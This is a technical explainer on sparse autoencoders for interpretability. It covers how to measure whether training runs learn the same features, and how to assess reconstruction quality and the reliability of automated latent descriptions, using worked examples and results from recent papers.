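# Stability and Quality in Sparse Autoencoder Concept Extraction: How to Measure the Trade-off and Compare Methods

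## What sparse autoencoders extract, and what stability, quality and diversity mean

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on vectors of numbers from inside a larger one. It rebuilds each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can name, such as a language, a style of legal citation or the ears of a rabbit. SAEs are a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network works by examining its internals and not just its outputs. They build on decades of work in sparse coding and dictionary learning, as Barez, Wu and colleagues recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

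Each hidden unit of an SAE is a latent, the direction it adds to the reconstruction is its atom, and the atoms together make up the dictionary. Two training runs can produce different dictionaries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on a feedforward layer of the language model Llama 3 8B (listed as Llama 3.1 8B in their methods section). The runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights. Only about 30% of the latents appeared in both runs.

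That count rests on a fairly strict rule. Every latent has one vector that detects it in the input and another, its atom, that writes it into the output. Paulo and Belrose paired the latents of the two runs one to one, once by the detecting vectors and once by the atoms. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.) The 30% figure also comes from a single configuration. It shows how low sharing can fall at scale, but it isn't a constant of the method. On Pythia 160M, a much smaller language model, SAEs with 32,768 latents shared 42% under the same rule. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of latents were stable when each input activated 64 of them, and almost none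 when each input activated 256.

Low overlap between runs matters even to someone who only wants to use the concepts, most obviously because retraining loses labels. Suppose a team has people or a language model describe all 131,000 latents, and then has to retrain. At 30% overlap, it can keep about 39,000 descriptions and must redo the rest. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) add in *Position* that other groups cannot replicate a finding about a latent that their own run does not contain. Steering a model along an atom, or removing a bias through one, also presupposes a well-defined target, they argue. They also point to SAEs trained on private data, where outsiders can see the dictionary and its labels but cannot check them against the data. Recurrence across runs is then some of the little evidence available to them.

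Features that an SAE misses are harder to notice. A single run is a poor basis for the complete list of features that some researchers have hoped to use to verify, for instance, that a model will never lie. Paulo and Belrose found that many latents without a counterpart in another run were still easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its nearest match in the other run had a cosine similarity of 0.10. The share of unmatched latents fell slowly as runs were added. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of a run's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. A sensible label also doesn't establish that a latent is real. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, cite earlier work in which SAEs on transformers with random weights still yielded plausible automatic explanations.

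### Activations and directions

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a vision model often handles an image as patches. At each layer, the network computes a vector called an activation for each token or patch. In GPT-2 small, each activation has 768 entries.

The individual entries of an activation vector, called neurons, are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds in several unrelated contexts. According to the linear representation hypothesis, concepts are instead directions in activation space, and the further an activation extends along a direction, the more strongly that concept is present. For example, the activation for a word in a French text about wine would be roughly the sum of a "French" vector, a "wine" vector and vectors for any other concepts present.

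A second hypothesis, superposition, holds that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions. This is possible because a space of 768 dimensions, which has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, has room for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. Two random directions in that space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04 in absolute value, and overlaps that small cause little interference if only a few concepts are present at a time. An SAE is therefore usually overcomplete, with many more latents than the activation has entries.

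An SAE can find such directions under favorable conditions. Song and colleagues drew 16 random directions in an 8-dimensional space, generated 50,000 data points that each mixed at most three of them, and trained an SAE with 16 latents, one for each direction, and the correct sparsity. The learned atoms matched the true directions with an average similarity of 0.97. For a real network, nobody knows the right number of latents or the right sparsity, and Paulo and Belrose cite evidence that some features are not single directions.

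### Concept extraction as dictionary learning

SAEs are one of several methods for the same job, and Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, set them side by side. Stack n activations of dimension d as the rows of a matrix A. The task is to find a dictionary D, whose m rows are the atoms, and a matrix of codes Z, whose entries give the amount of each atom in each activation, so that Z times D comes close to A:

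minimize ‖A − ZD‖² over Z and D, subject to constraints

The squared double bars denote the sum of all squared entries. (Fel and colleagues store the atoms as columns, so they write ZDᵀ.) The constraints rule out trivial solutions, such as using the d coordinate axes as the dictionary and A itself as the codes, which would reproduce the data perfectly without explaining anything about it.

| Method | Constraint | What follows |
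|---|---|---|
| k-means | Each row of Z has a single 1 and is otherwise 0 | Each activation gets one atom, the centre of its cluster |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Atoms are perpendicular and of length 1 | There are at most d atoms, and nearly all of them take part in every activation |
| Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) | Z and D have no negative entries | Atoms can only add up, and the activations must be non-negative too |
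| SAE | An encoder network computes Z, with at most K non-zero entries per row | There can be far more atoms than dimensions, with few in use at once |

K-means can capture both properties of the French wine text only if it has a cluster for the combination. PCA can mix properties freely but has at most d atoms. An SAE can in principle use one latent for "French" and another for "wine", and reuse each in other texts.

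SAEs are also attractive because they scale. They train by backpropagation on batches of data, which the usual solvers for the older methods do not. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. But an SAE has to compute its codes in one pass through a very simple encoder, whereas classical sparse coding searches for the best code for each activation. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, bring that search back as a way to make runs agree.

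### Inside a sparse autoencoder

For a single activation x, the encoder computes a code z and the decoder computes a reconstruction x̂:

z = σ(Ex + e)

x̂ = z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + … + zₘDₘ + b

Each row of the matrix E is the detecting vector of one latent, and e holds one bias per latent. The function σ sets most entries of z to zero and leaves none of them negative. D₁ to Dₘ are the atoms and b is a constant offset. Training adjusts E, e, D and b to make this loss small:

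loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z)

The first term is the reconstruction error. S(z) penalizes codes that are not sparse, and λ sets the weight of this penalty, which some designs omit. Standard recipes also fix every atom's length at 1. Otherwise, training could lower a penalty on the size of z by lengthening the atoms and shrinking the codes, without making the codes sparser.

In a toy example, activations have two entries and the SAE has three latents. The atoms are D₁ = (1, 0), D₂ = (0, 1) and D₃ = (0.6, 0.8), the rows of E equal the atoms, and all biases are zero. The input activation is x = (1.3, 1.9).

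1. The encoder takes the inner product of x with each row of E. This gives 1.3 for the first latent, 1.9 for the second, and 0.6 × 1.3 + 0.8 × 1.9 = 2.3 for the third.
2. Suppose σ keeps only the largest value. The code is then z = (0, 0, 2.3).
3. The decoder returns 2.3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.38, 1.84).
4. The squared error is 0.08² + 0.06² = 0.01. The squared length of x is 5.3, so a single latent has accounted for all but 0.2% of it.

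If the third latent tends to respond to text about wine, a reader would interpret the result as "wine, at strength 2.3". If σ had kept all three values, the decoder would have returned (2.68, 3.74), about twice the input. The common types of SAE differ mainly in their choice of σ and S.

An L1 SAE uses the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero, and penalizes the sum of the entries of z. The penalty grows with the size of the active latents as well as their number, so it shrinks correct values. In the toy example, with λ = 0.1, the loss is lowest when the third latent is 2.25 instead of 2.3. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a separate distortion caused by ReLU, in which one bias determines both whether a latent is active and the point from which its strength is measured. A bias of −2 on every latent would set the first two to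 zero, as desired, but it would also reduce the third from 2.3 to 0.3, and rescaling afterwards only partly corrects this.

A TopK SAE keeps the k largest values for each input and sets the rest to zero, as in step 2 above. It needs no penalty, and k directly sets L0, the average number of active latents per input. The 30% figure comes from TopK SAEs. Song and colleagues mistakenly attribute it to standard SAEs, but Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between seeds with L1 training.

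TopK uses the same number of latents for a comma as for a dense technical phrase. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applies the limit to a whole batch instead. If k is 64 and the batch holds 1,000 activations, the 64,000 largest latent values across the batch are kept, so a complex input can use more latents than a simple one. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking so that the code for one input does not depend on the other inputs in the batch.

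In a JumpReLU SAE, each latent learns its own threshold. Values above the threshold pass unchanged and values below it become zero, so in the toy example, 2.3 stays 2.3 if the thresholds are 2. The penalty is L0 itself, the number of active latents. Because this count changes in jumps, it has no useful gradient for training, so *Jumping Ahead* (2024), which introduced the design, substitutes an artificial slope in a narrow window around each threshold. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a large public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses JumpReLU SAEs.

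### The three properties

Stability is agreement between the dictionaries of separate runs at the end of training. Reordering the latents does not change the SAE's function, so any measurement starts by pairing atoms across the dictionaries. In the ideal case, which Song and colleagues define formally, every atom has a partner in the other dictionary that differs from it at most by a scale factor. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, distinguish stability from stabilization, in which runs that begin with different dictionaries converge as they train. The distinction matters because two runs that begin with the same dictionary may agree at the end simply because neither moved far.

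A dictionary can be stable but have poor quality and little diversity. If every atom points almost exactly along the average activation, each run finds the same average, so the runs agree almost perfectly. But the reconstruction contains little beyond that average, and thousands of latents represent essentially one direction. Real dictionaries can have a mild form of this problem. Brzozowski and Chung warn that atoms clustered near the data mean have high cosine similarity regardless of what they encode.

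Quality covers how accurately a dictionary's atoms rebuild the activations from few latents, how easily people can tell what a latent responds to, and how useful the latents are in a further task, such as detecting a property of the text. A dictionary can do well on one of these measures and poorly on another. For example, Gao and colleagues note that an SAE with unlimited latents, only one of them active at a time, could reconstruct everything perfectly by spreading atoms densely through the space, but would have no interpretable structure.

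A dictionary can have high quality without stability or diversity. Suppose nearly all the variance in an image model's activations lies in one plane, laid out like a colour wheel, while shape and texture contribute only faintly outside it. One run learns three atoms at 120 degrees to each other, for red, green and blue, and any point in the plane is a weighted sum of at most two of them. A second run learns atoms for yellow, cyan and magenta, which are the first three rotated by 60 degrees. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well, and their atoms are easy to label. But the closest atoms across the two runs have a cosine similarity of only 0.5, so none match at the 0.7 threshold, and neither dictionary has an atom for an edge or an ear.

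Diversity is the number of distinct directions or concepts that a dictionary covers, which may be far below the number of latents it contains. Some latents are dead, meaning they never or almost never activate. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead when they took no countermeasures, and they cite an SAE in which 12 million of 34 million latents were alive. Live latents can also duplicate one another or split one concept into narrow parts.

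A dictionary can easily be diverse without being stable or high in quality. If every atom is drawn at random, separately for each run, the atoms in 768 dimensions are nearly perpendicular to one another and together span the space. But two such dictionaries share almost no atoms, a few active latents reconstruct an activation poorly, and the atoms don't represent anything.

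## Measuring agreement between runs

Two runs with m atoms each leave m² pairs of atoms to compare. Call the dictionaries D and D′. Every measure of agreement between atoms starts from the cosine similarities of these pairs:

c(i, j) = Dᵢ · D′ⱼ / (‖Dᵢ‖ ‖D′ⱼ‖)

The measures differ in how they match each atom to one in another run and in how they combine the results into one number. Either choice can change which of two methods looks more stable.

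### Averages over paired atoms

The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing π with the highest total similarity. Averaging over the pairs gives the Hungarian similarity:

Hungarian similarity = (1/m) · max over π of Σᵢ c(i, π(i))

Two copies of one dictionary have a similarity of exactly 1, even if their atoms are in a different order. Brzozowski and Chung report a distance, one minus this similarity, so lower is better in their results. Choi and colleagues report the similarity itself and call it decoder cosine similarity.

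The Pairwise Dictionary Mean Correlation Coefficient (PW-MCC) of Song and colleagues is the same average with absolute values:

PW-MCC = (1/m) · max over π of Σᵢ |c(i, π(i))|

PW-MCC compares atoms by the absolute value of their cosine similarity. This convention comes from independent component analysis, an older technique for separating mixed signals, where the sign of a recovered signal is arbitrary. In most SAEs the sign matters because codes cannot be negative, so atoms v and −v push the reconstruction in opposite directions. PW-MCC still counts them as a perfect match. Keeping the sign is safer unless the design allows negative codes. It also helps to check how a paper handles the sign, since Choi and colleagues write their score with signed cosines but say they match atoms by absolute values.

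A cheaper measure drops the one-to-one condition. Mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS) gives each atom its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, even if other atoms have the same neighbour:

MMCS from D to D′ = (1/m) · Σᵢ maxⱼ c(i, j)

According to Brzozowski and Chung, MMCS comes from the first public report on SAEs for interpretability, which Lee Sharkey and co-authors released in 2022. Computing it takes one pass over the table of similarities, while the Hungarian algorithm's running time grows roughly with the cube of m. Brzozowski and Chung therefore use the nearest-neighbour version to follow runs during training and the Hungarian version for the final comparison.

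The saving has a price, which a pair of two-atom dictionaries makes visible:

| | D′₁ = (1, 0) | D′₂ = (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| D₁ = (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| D₂ = (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | 0.28 |

From D to D′, both atoms have (1, 0) as their nearest neighbour, so MMCS is (1 + 0.96)/2 = 0.98. In the other direction, the highest similarity for (0, 1) is only 0.28, and MMCS is 0.64. The Hungarian value is also 0.64, because the matching must be one-to-one and the alternative pairing would score only 0.48. If (0, 1) stood for a concept, the run that produced D missed it and learned a near-copy of (1, 0) instead. The 0.98 alone would not reveal this. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) averages the two directions, which here would give 0.81 and only partly reflect the missing concept.

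On real SAEs the two rules have so far given nearly the same answer. Paulo and Belrose compared them latent by latent on Pythia 160M and found the same value for the vast majority, because the Hungarian algorithm had mostly paired latents with their nearest neighbours. Gerasimov and colleagues compared the sets of latents that found a match under each rule, and 97.8% of the latents in either set were in both. Nearest neighbours are therefore a reasonable shortcut for ordinary TopK SAEs, but a riskier one for a method that might produce many near-copies.

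One-to-one matching doesn't stop duplicate atoms from inflating the score if both runs contain them, because the algorithm can pair duplicates with each other. Choi and colleagues trained a version of their method without its penalty on similar atoms, using activations from the vision model CLIP. This version had a Hungarian similarity of 0.85, compared with 0.78 for the full method, but about 5,600 of its 12,288 atoms were near-duplicates, compared with one in the full method. When they removed duplicates before matching, the score of the version without the penalty fell, while the full method's score stayed high.

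Unrelated dictionaries score above zero. Two sets of 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions have an MMCS of about 0.14, because each atom is matched to the closest of many candidates. The chance level is far higher in few dimensions. By a rough calculation, two random sets of 16 directions in eight dimensions have a PW-MCC of about 0.6. Song and colleagues used the same sizes in their synthetic test, where the L1 SAE matched the true directions at 0.63, barely above chance, and the TopK SAE matched them at 0.97, far above it.

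### Counting latents above a threshold

An average of 0.8 could mean that every atom moved a little. It could also mean that three quarters of the atoms have exact counterparts and the rest have partners at 0.2. Paulo and Belrose found a pattern more like the second, with one cluster of matched latents at high similarity and another at low similarity. For such a distribution, a count is more informative than a mean:

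share matched = (1/m) · number of atoms i with maxⱼ c(i, j) ≥ θ

The usual threshold θ is 0.7, which is fairly loose. It corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, at which just under half of an atom's squared length lies along its partner. Random atoms in 768 dimensions practically never reach this threshold, but in eight dimensions more than two in five would have a partner above it among 16 candidates if the sign is ignored.

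Some evidence links similarity in this range to similarity of meaning. Song and colleagues had a language model describe both latents of a matched pair and rate how similar the descriptions were from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine similarity between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1, and pairs above 0.58 averaged 8.3. Each average comes from only 20 pairs, and the top bin is too wide to show whether 0.7 is a better threshold than 0.6 or 0.8, so the choice is partly convention.

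Gerasimov and colleagues varied the threshold for several types of SAE to test how much the choice matters. A stricter threshold lowered the share of stable latents for every type, but the ranking of the types stayed the same. In a control on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable share collapsed over a wide range of thresholds, while SAEs on the trained GPT-2 kept a large stable set. Comparing methods at one threshold is therefore fairly safe, but a percentage measured at 0.7 is not comparable to one measured at 0.9.

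The strict rule behind the 30% figure of Paulo and Belrose also compares the detecting vectors. With π_D for the Hungarian pairing of the atoms and π_E for that of the detecting vectors, latent i counts as shared if

π_D(i) = π_E(i) = j, cos(Dᵢ, D′ⱼ) ≥ 0.7 and cos(Eᵢ, E′ⱼ) ≥ 0.7

The rule suits questions about reusing labels, but it can reject a good match. If the other run has two nearly identical latents, a latent may be matched to the first under one pairing and to the second under the other, so it counts as unshared. Paulo and Belrose found that latents with conflicting partners mostly had low similarities under both pairings, which suggests that such false rejections were uncommon in their SAEs.

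The gap between the loose and the strict count is very large in an experiment by Jedryszek and Crook. They trained SAEs with 1,568 latents on images of handwritten digits, using three seeds for each of two recipes, one of which added a penalty on the squared size of the weights. Both recipes started each atom equal to its detecting vector and kept the atoms at length 1.

| Recipe | MMCS | Nearest neighbour above 0.7 | Shared under the strict rule |
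|---|---|---|---|
| No weight penalty | 0.48 | 48.3% | 1.7% |
| Squared-weight penalty | 0.39 | 42.9% | 12.5% |

The penalty lowered agreement on the two looser measures but raised it sevenfold on the strict one. Without the penalty, nearly half the atoms had a close neighbour in the other run, but almost none of these latents passed the full test. The runs may have learned similar atoms with different detecting vectors, or many atoms may have shared the same few close neighbours. Reporting only one measure could make the penalty appear to help or hurt agreement, depending on the measure.

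### Reappearance probability

Two runs can show whether a latent recurred once. To estimate how often it recurs in general, Gerasimov and colleagues choose one run as the anchor and look for each of its latents in N others:

p̂ᵢ = (1/N) · number of other runs with an atom at cosine similarity ≥ 0.7 to Dᵢ

This estimates the probability that latent i reappears in another run. Averaging it over all latents of the anchor gives the earlier measure, the average share of latents matched between the anchor and another run, but it also provides a value for each latent.

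In their main experiment, they trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, so an anchor can be compared with 95 other runs. They call a latent unstable if p̂ is at most 0.05, meaning it appeared in no more than 4 of those 95 runs, and stable if p̂ is at least 0.95, meaning it appeared in 91 or more. The mean p̂ was about 0.75, with many latents close to 1, a smaller group close to 0, and relatively few in between.

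Few projects can do 96 runs, and the cut-offs become unreliable with fewer. For example, a latent with a true probability of 0.9 is below the cut-off for stable. With 95 comparisons, it would still pass by chance about 3% of the time. With 20 comparisons, it would need only 19 matches and would pass about 39% of the time. Many papers use three seeds, which give two comparisons, so the estimate can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. Three runs can support an average over thousands of latents, but a claim about one particular latent needs many more runs.

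Small differences in these fractions may also be unreliable. Gerasimov and colleagues report 9.8% unstable and 52.2% stable latents in one table, but 8.0% and 44.7% in another, for nominally the same GPT-2 setting.

A reappearance probability is specific to one training recipe and to what the seeds change, which varies between papers. A low value doesn't prove that other runs missed the information, because they may cover the same subspace with different atoms.

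### Agreement of the codes

Two runs can have the same atoms and still represent an input with different concepts. In the earlier toy SAE with atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), one run may encode the activation (1.3, 1.9) as 2.3 times the third atom. Another run with identical atoms but a different encoder may use 1.3 times the first and 1.9 times the second. Every measure based on atoms alone gives these runs a perfect score, although their codes have no active latent in common.

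Choi and colleagues measure this by keeping the Hungarian pairing of the atoms and correlating the codes of paired latents across many inputs:

code agreement = (1/m) · Σᵢ corr(zᵢ, z′_π(i))

Here corr is the Pearson correlation. They call the result the mean coefficient correlation (MCC). Song and colleagues use "MCC" for a different quantity, a cosine between atoms that doesn't involve inputs, so the two sets of numbers aren't comparable.

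Runs of the same method can learn similar atoms but produce different codes. Choi and colleagues compared seven methods on CLIP activations, with 12,288 atoms and about 128 active per input. One of them, MP-SAE, picks atoms one at a time, each to explain what the earlier picks left over. It ranked second for atom similarity (0.694) but second to last for code correlation (0.276). An ordinary TopK SAE had lower atom similarity (0.558) but much higher code correlation (0.499). A plausible reason for MP-SAE's low code correlation is that a slightly different first pick changes what all later picks have to explain.

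Bad pairing does not explain the gap. Choi and colleagues also paired latents by their average activity on each of 50,000 images, ignoring the atoms. With this pairing, the code correlation of MP-SAE rose only from 0.276 to 0.288. The methods ranked the same as before, except that MP-SAE and another design swapped second and third place on atom similarity.

An SAE with nearly correct atoms can still have noticeably wrong codes. In a synthetic test with 3,072 known directions, a ReLU SAE recovered the directions at a similarity of 0.983, but its codes correlated with the true ones at only 0.833. Most of this error came from the encoder, because the correlation rose to 0.975 when Choi and colleagues kept the same dictionary and searched for the best code for each input.

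In their synthetic tests, where the true atoms and codes were known, disagreement between runs was a good warning sign of poor recovery. Across methods and data settings, similarity of atoms between runs correlated at 0.90 with recovery of the true atoms, and the corresponding correlation for codes was 0.99. Nobody can check this on real activations, and runs that share a flaw can agree without being right.

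Code agreement depends on the inputs used to measure it, and the correlation for a rarely active latent depends on only a few of them. Measuring it also takes more computation, because every SAE has to process the evaluation data, whereas atoms can be compared from the weights alone.

### Data that sit away from the origin

Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors from the origin. Activations often have a mean far from the origin, and atoms that stay close to the data then share that mean as a component. For example, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) are perpendicular, but adding the offset (0, 0, 2) to both gives (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 2). These have an inner product of 4 and a length of √5 each, so their cosine similarity is 4/5 = 0.8, which counts as a match at the 0.7 threshold. With the same offset, even the opposite directions (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0) would reach 0.6.

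For unit vectors with true similarity c and a perpendicular offset of length r, the measured similarity is

(c + r²) / (1 + r²)

The offset leaves perfect matches at 1 and raises all other scores, with the worst matches gaining the most. This makes good and bad dictionaries harder to tell apart, because their scores are closer together near the top of the scale.

Brzozowski and Chung averaged the cosine similarity over pairs of k-means centroids (the centres of clusters of activations) before and after centring the data, which means subtracting the mean activation.

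| Model | Before centring | After centring |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m, layer 6 | 0.362 | 0.002 |
| DINOv2, a vision model | 0.298 | −0.001 |

In the formula above, an average similarity of 0.362 between otherwise perpendicular directions implies an offset of about 0.75. With that offset, a pair with a true similarity of 0.53 would pass the 0.7 threshold.

These figures are for centroids, not trained atoms. A standard SAE has a separate constant b that can absorb the mean, so its atoms need not contain it. The bias is mainly a concern for comparisons in which one method starts its atoms at data points or ties them to data points throughout training. It is part of the dispute over archetypal SAEs, which tie their atoms to data points throughout training.

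The remedy is to centre the activations before clustering and account for their mean in the decoder's constant. Some pipelines also divide each coordinate by its standard deviation. Brzozowski and Chung argue that this step is unnecessary for a valid cosine and hard to justify in language models, where the coordinate system is arbitrary. For dictionaries that someone else trained, a simple check is to compute the average similarity between randomly chosen atoms from the two runs. If it is well above zero, a shared offset may be inflating the matched scores too.

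### Dead latents, rare latents and dictionary size

A latent that dies early in training may stay close to its starting weights. It then lowers the score if the runs started from different weights, because it matches nothing, and raises the score if they started from the same weights, because it matches perfectly. Leaving dead latents out avoids both distortions, but the score then measures how much of the surviving dictionary recurs rather than how much of the whole dictionary does.

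The shared fraction can change a lot when only live latents are counted. For the recipe with the squared-weight penalty on handwritten digits, Jedryszek and Crook report that it rose from 12.5% of all latents to 22.5% of the live ones. With a penalty on absolute weights and no link between atoms and detecting vectors at the start, it fell from 3.2% of all latents to 0.6% of the live ones. Most of the latents that the strict rule counted as shared in that recipe were therefore dead.

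Reporting shared latents as a percentage of live latents can also exaggerate a gain. On Pythia-70M, the squared-weight penalty raised the strictly shared fraction of live latents from under 2% to about 35%. But at the sparsity level for which Jedryszek and Crook give counts, all 16,384 latents were alive without the penalty and only 1,699 with it, so the number of shared latents rose from at most about 330 to about 600. Definitions of "dead" also differ between papers. Jedryszek and Crook discard latents whose atom and detecting vector have a cosine similarity of 0.1 or less, while Choi and colleagues discard those active on fewer than one input in a million.

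Rare latents are alive but recur less reliably. For a TopK SAE on Pythia-160M, Song and colleagues sorted matched pairs by how often they activate per million tokens:

| Activations per million tokens | Latents | Mean similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

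The average over these latents is 0.83, or roughly 0.9 if each latent is weighted by its activations. The plain average counts every latent in the dictionary equally, while the weighted average mainly reflects the latents that activate in typical text. For someone searching for a rare but dangerous behaviour, the top rows of the table are more useful than either average.

Dictionary size affects scores by changing what the SAE learns, and the direction of the effect depends on the model and layer. When Gerasimov and colleagues enlarged TopK dictionaries from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the unstable fraction fell from 21.9% to 8.8% on layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose from 6.2% to 46.8% on layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

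Size also changes which atoms enter the average when the two dictionaries differ in size. This matters for Ground-Truth MCC (GT-MCC), which Song and colleagues use on synthetic data to compare a learned dictionary with the true directions. The formula is that of PW-MCC, but the average covers only as many pairs as the smaller dictionary has atoms. They tried one SAE that was too large for its data and another that was too small:

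| SAE latents | True directions | GT-MCC | PW-MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 80 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 80 | 800 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

Song and colleagues attribute the gap for the oversized SAE to ambiguity. The SAE has more atoms than there are true directions, so several atoms can match one direction about equally well, and different runs learn different ones. Part of the gap may also come from the averaging, because GT-MCC leaves out the 80 atoms that fit the true directions worst, while PW-MCC includes all 160. For the undersized SAE, at least 720 of the 800 true directions have no matching atom, and the score of 0.75 doesn't account for them.

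### Which metric answers which question

Signed Hungarian similarity on centred activations is the best default for a single overall number because it matches atoms one-to-one and needs no threshold. It is too coarse for decisions about individual latents, and it does not detect disagreement between encoders.

| Question | Metric | Report with it |
|---|---|---|
| How similar are two dictionaries overall? | Hungarian similarity, or PW-MCC if codes can be negative | The score of random dictionaries of the same size, and the number of duplicates |
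| Are two runs converging during training? | MMCS at regular intervals | The value before the first training step |
| Did a run lose directions that another run found? | Share matched, starting from the run that found them | The threshold, and the share in the other direction |
| How many labels can carry over to a retrained SAE? | Fraction shared under the strict rule | The number of live latents in both runs |
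| Is this particular latent likely to recur? | Reappearance probability | The number of runs, and what the seeds changed |
| Do two runs describe the same input in the same way? | Code agreement | The evaluation data, and how latents were paired |
| Does a method recover known directions in synthetic data? | GT-MCC | The number of true directions without a partner |

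## Measuring the quality of extracted concepts

A method that makes concepts more consistent across runs may reduce faithfulness to the activations without reducing interpretability or usefulness for a task, or the reverse. A claim that a method improves stability without reducing quality therefore depends on which kind of quality the researchers measured and whether their measure was precise enough to show a loss.

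### Faithfulness to the activations

Explained variance (EV) compares the reconstruction error with the spread of the activations around their mean x̄:

EV = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

Both sums run over the evaluation inputs. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and a dictionary that returns the mean for every input scores 0. Suppose an SAE reconstructs the activations (10, 1) and (10, −1) as (10, 0.5) and (10, −0.5). The squared errors sum to 0.5. The mean activation is (10, 0), and the squared distances from it sum to 2, so EV is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75.

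Subtracting the mean in the denominator changes the score substantially when the activations lie far from the origin. If the denominator were instead the total squared length of the activations, 202, the same SAE would score 0.998, and a dictionary that always returned the mean would score 0.99. Such a dictionary can also be almost perfectly stable, so omitting the subtraction could give a worthless method excellent scores for both quality and stability.

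EV weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it. The network may hardly use a direction with large variance and depend heavily on one with little. Recovered cross-entropy, which some papers call loss recovered, tests this by putting the reconstructions back into the language model and letting it predict the next token. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a widely used suite of SAE evaluations, define it from three values of the model's prediction loss:

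recovered cross-entropy = (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

H_orig is the loss of the unmodified model, H* is the loss when reconstructions replace the activations, and H₀ is the loss when zeros replace them. If these are 3.0, 3.2 and 11.0, the score is (3.2 − 11.0)/(3.0 − 11.0) = 0.975.

That score looks nearly perfect only because replacing a layer with zeros is so destructive. A loss increase of 0.2 means the model typically gives the correct next token about 18% less probability. A second SAE with H* = 3.4 raises the loss twice as much and still scores 0.95, so the plain difference H* − H_orig is also worth checking.

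Neither measure is very informative without L0. The SAEBench charts include a baseline that uses principal components as latents and reconstructs every activation perfectly, but nearly all its components are active on every input.

### Automated interpretation, step by step

Nobody can read 65,000 latents by hand, so researchers have a language model do it. The SAEBench version works like this:

1. Run the SAE on 2 million tokens of text and pick 1,000 latents that are not dead.
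2. For each latent, collect the passages that activate it most strongly, along with others sampled in proportion to their activation. Mark the tokens on which the latent is active.
3. Give these passages to a language model, which writes a short description of the latent.
4. Assemble 14 unmarked passages: two of the strongest, two sampled by activation and ten at random.
5. Give the description and the shuffled passages to a judge model, which predicts which ones activate the latent. The score is its accuracy.

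If none of the random passages activates the latent, the baseline score is 0.71, because a judge that always answers "no" gets ten of 14 right. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured an average of 0.84 for one of the Gemma Scope SAEs, which is less than half of the way from 0.71 to a perfect score.

A latent's score should not depend on who runs the evaluation. To test this, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored roughly 250 latents per experiment from SAEs on two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They varied the text corpus, the random draw of example passages, the model that writes the description, and the wording of the description, one at a time. They also compared four ways of scoring. Detection is the passage-level test above, but scored by how well the judge separates the two kinds of passage.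 In simulation, the judge predicts how strongly the latent activates on every token. In fuzzing, the judge decides whether marked tokens fit the description. Purity measures whether the latent's strongest activations belong to the described concept.

They summarize reliability with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

ICC = variance between latents / (variance between latents + variance within a latent across conditions)

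An ICC of 1 means that every latent keeps its score when the condition changes. At 0.5, a latent's own score varies as much across conditions as scores differ between latents. Near zero, a single score carries almost no information about the latent. The estimates for Pythia and Apertus, in that order, were:

| What changed | Detection | Simulation | Purity | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.12, 0.11 | 0.08, 0.02 |
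| Draw of passages | 0.18, 0.07 | −0.02, −0.05 | −0.01, −0.08 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Describing model | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.48, 0.29 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.65, 0.85 | 0.24, 0.27 |

The second row is the most worrying because only the sampled passages changed. For every score except fuzzing, the ten best latents on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as often as they would by chance. The corpus row is harder to interpret, since a latent for source code may have little to respond to in Wikipedia. But reliability was also poor between the Pile and C4, two collections of general text.

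The draw accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores on Pythia, and SAE design for less than 7%. The largest share for design under any score was 11%, for detection on Apertus, where the corpus accounted for 50%. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that differences between papers may come from their pipelines rather than their SAEs.

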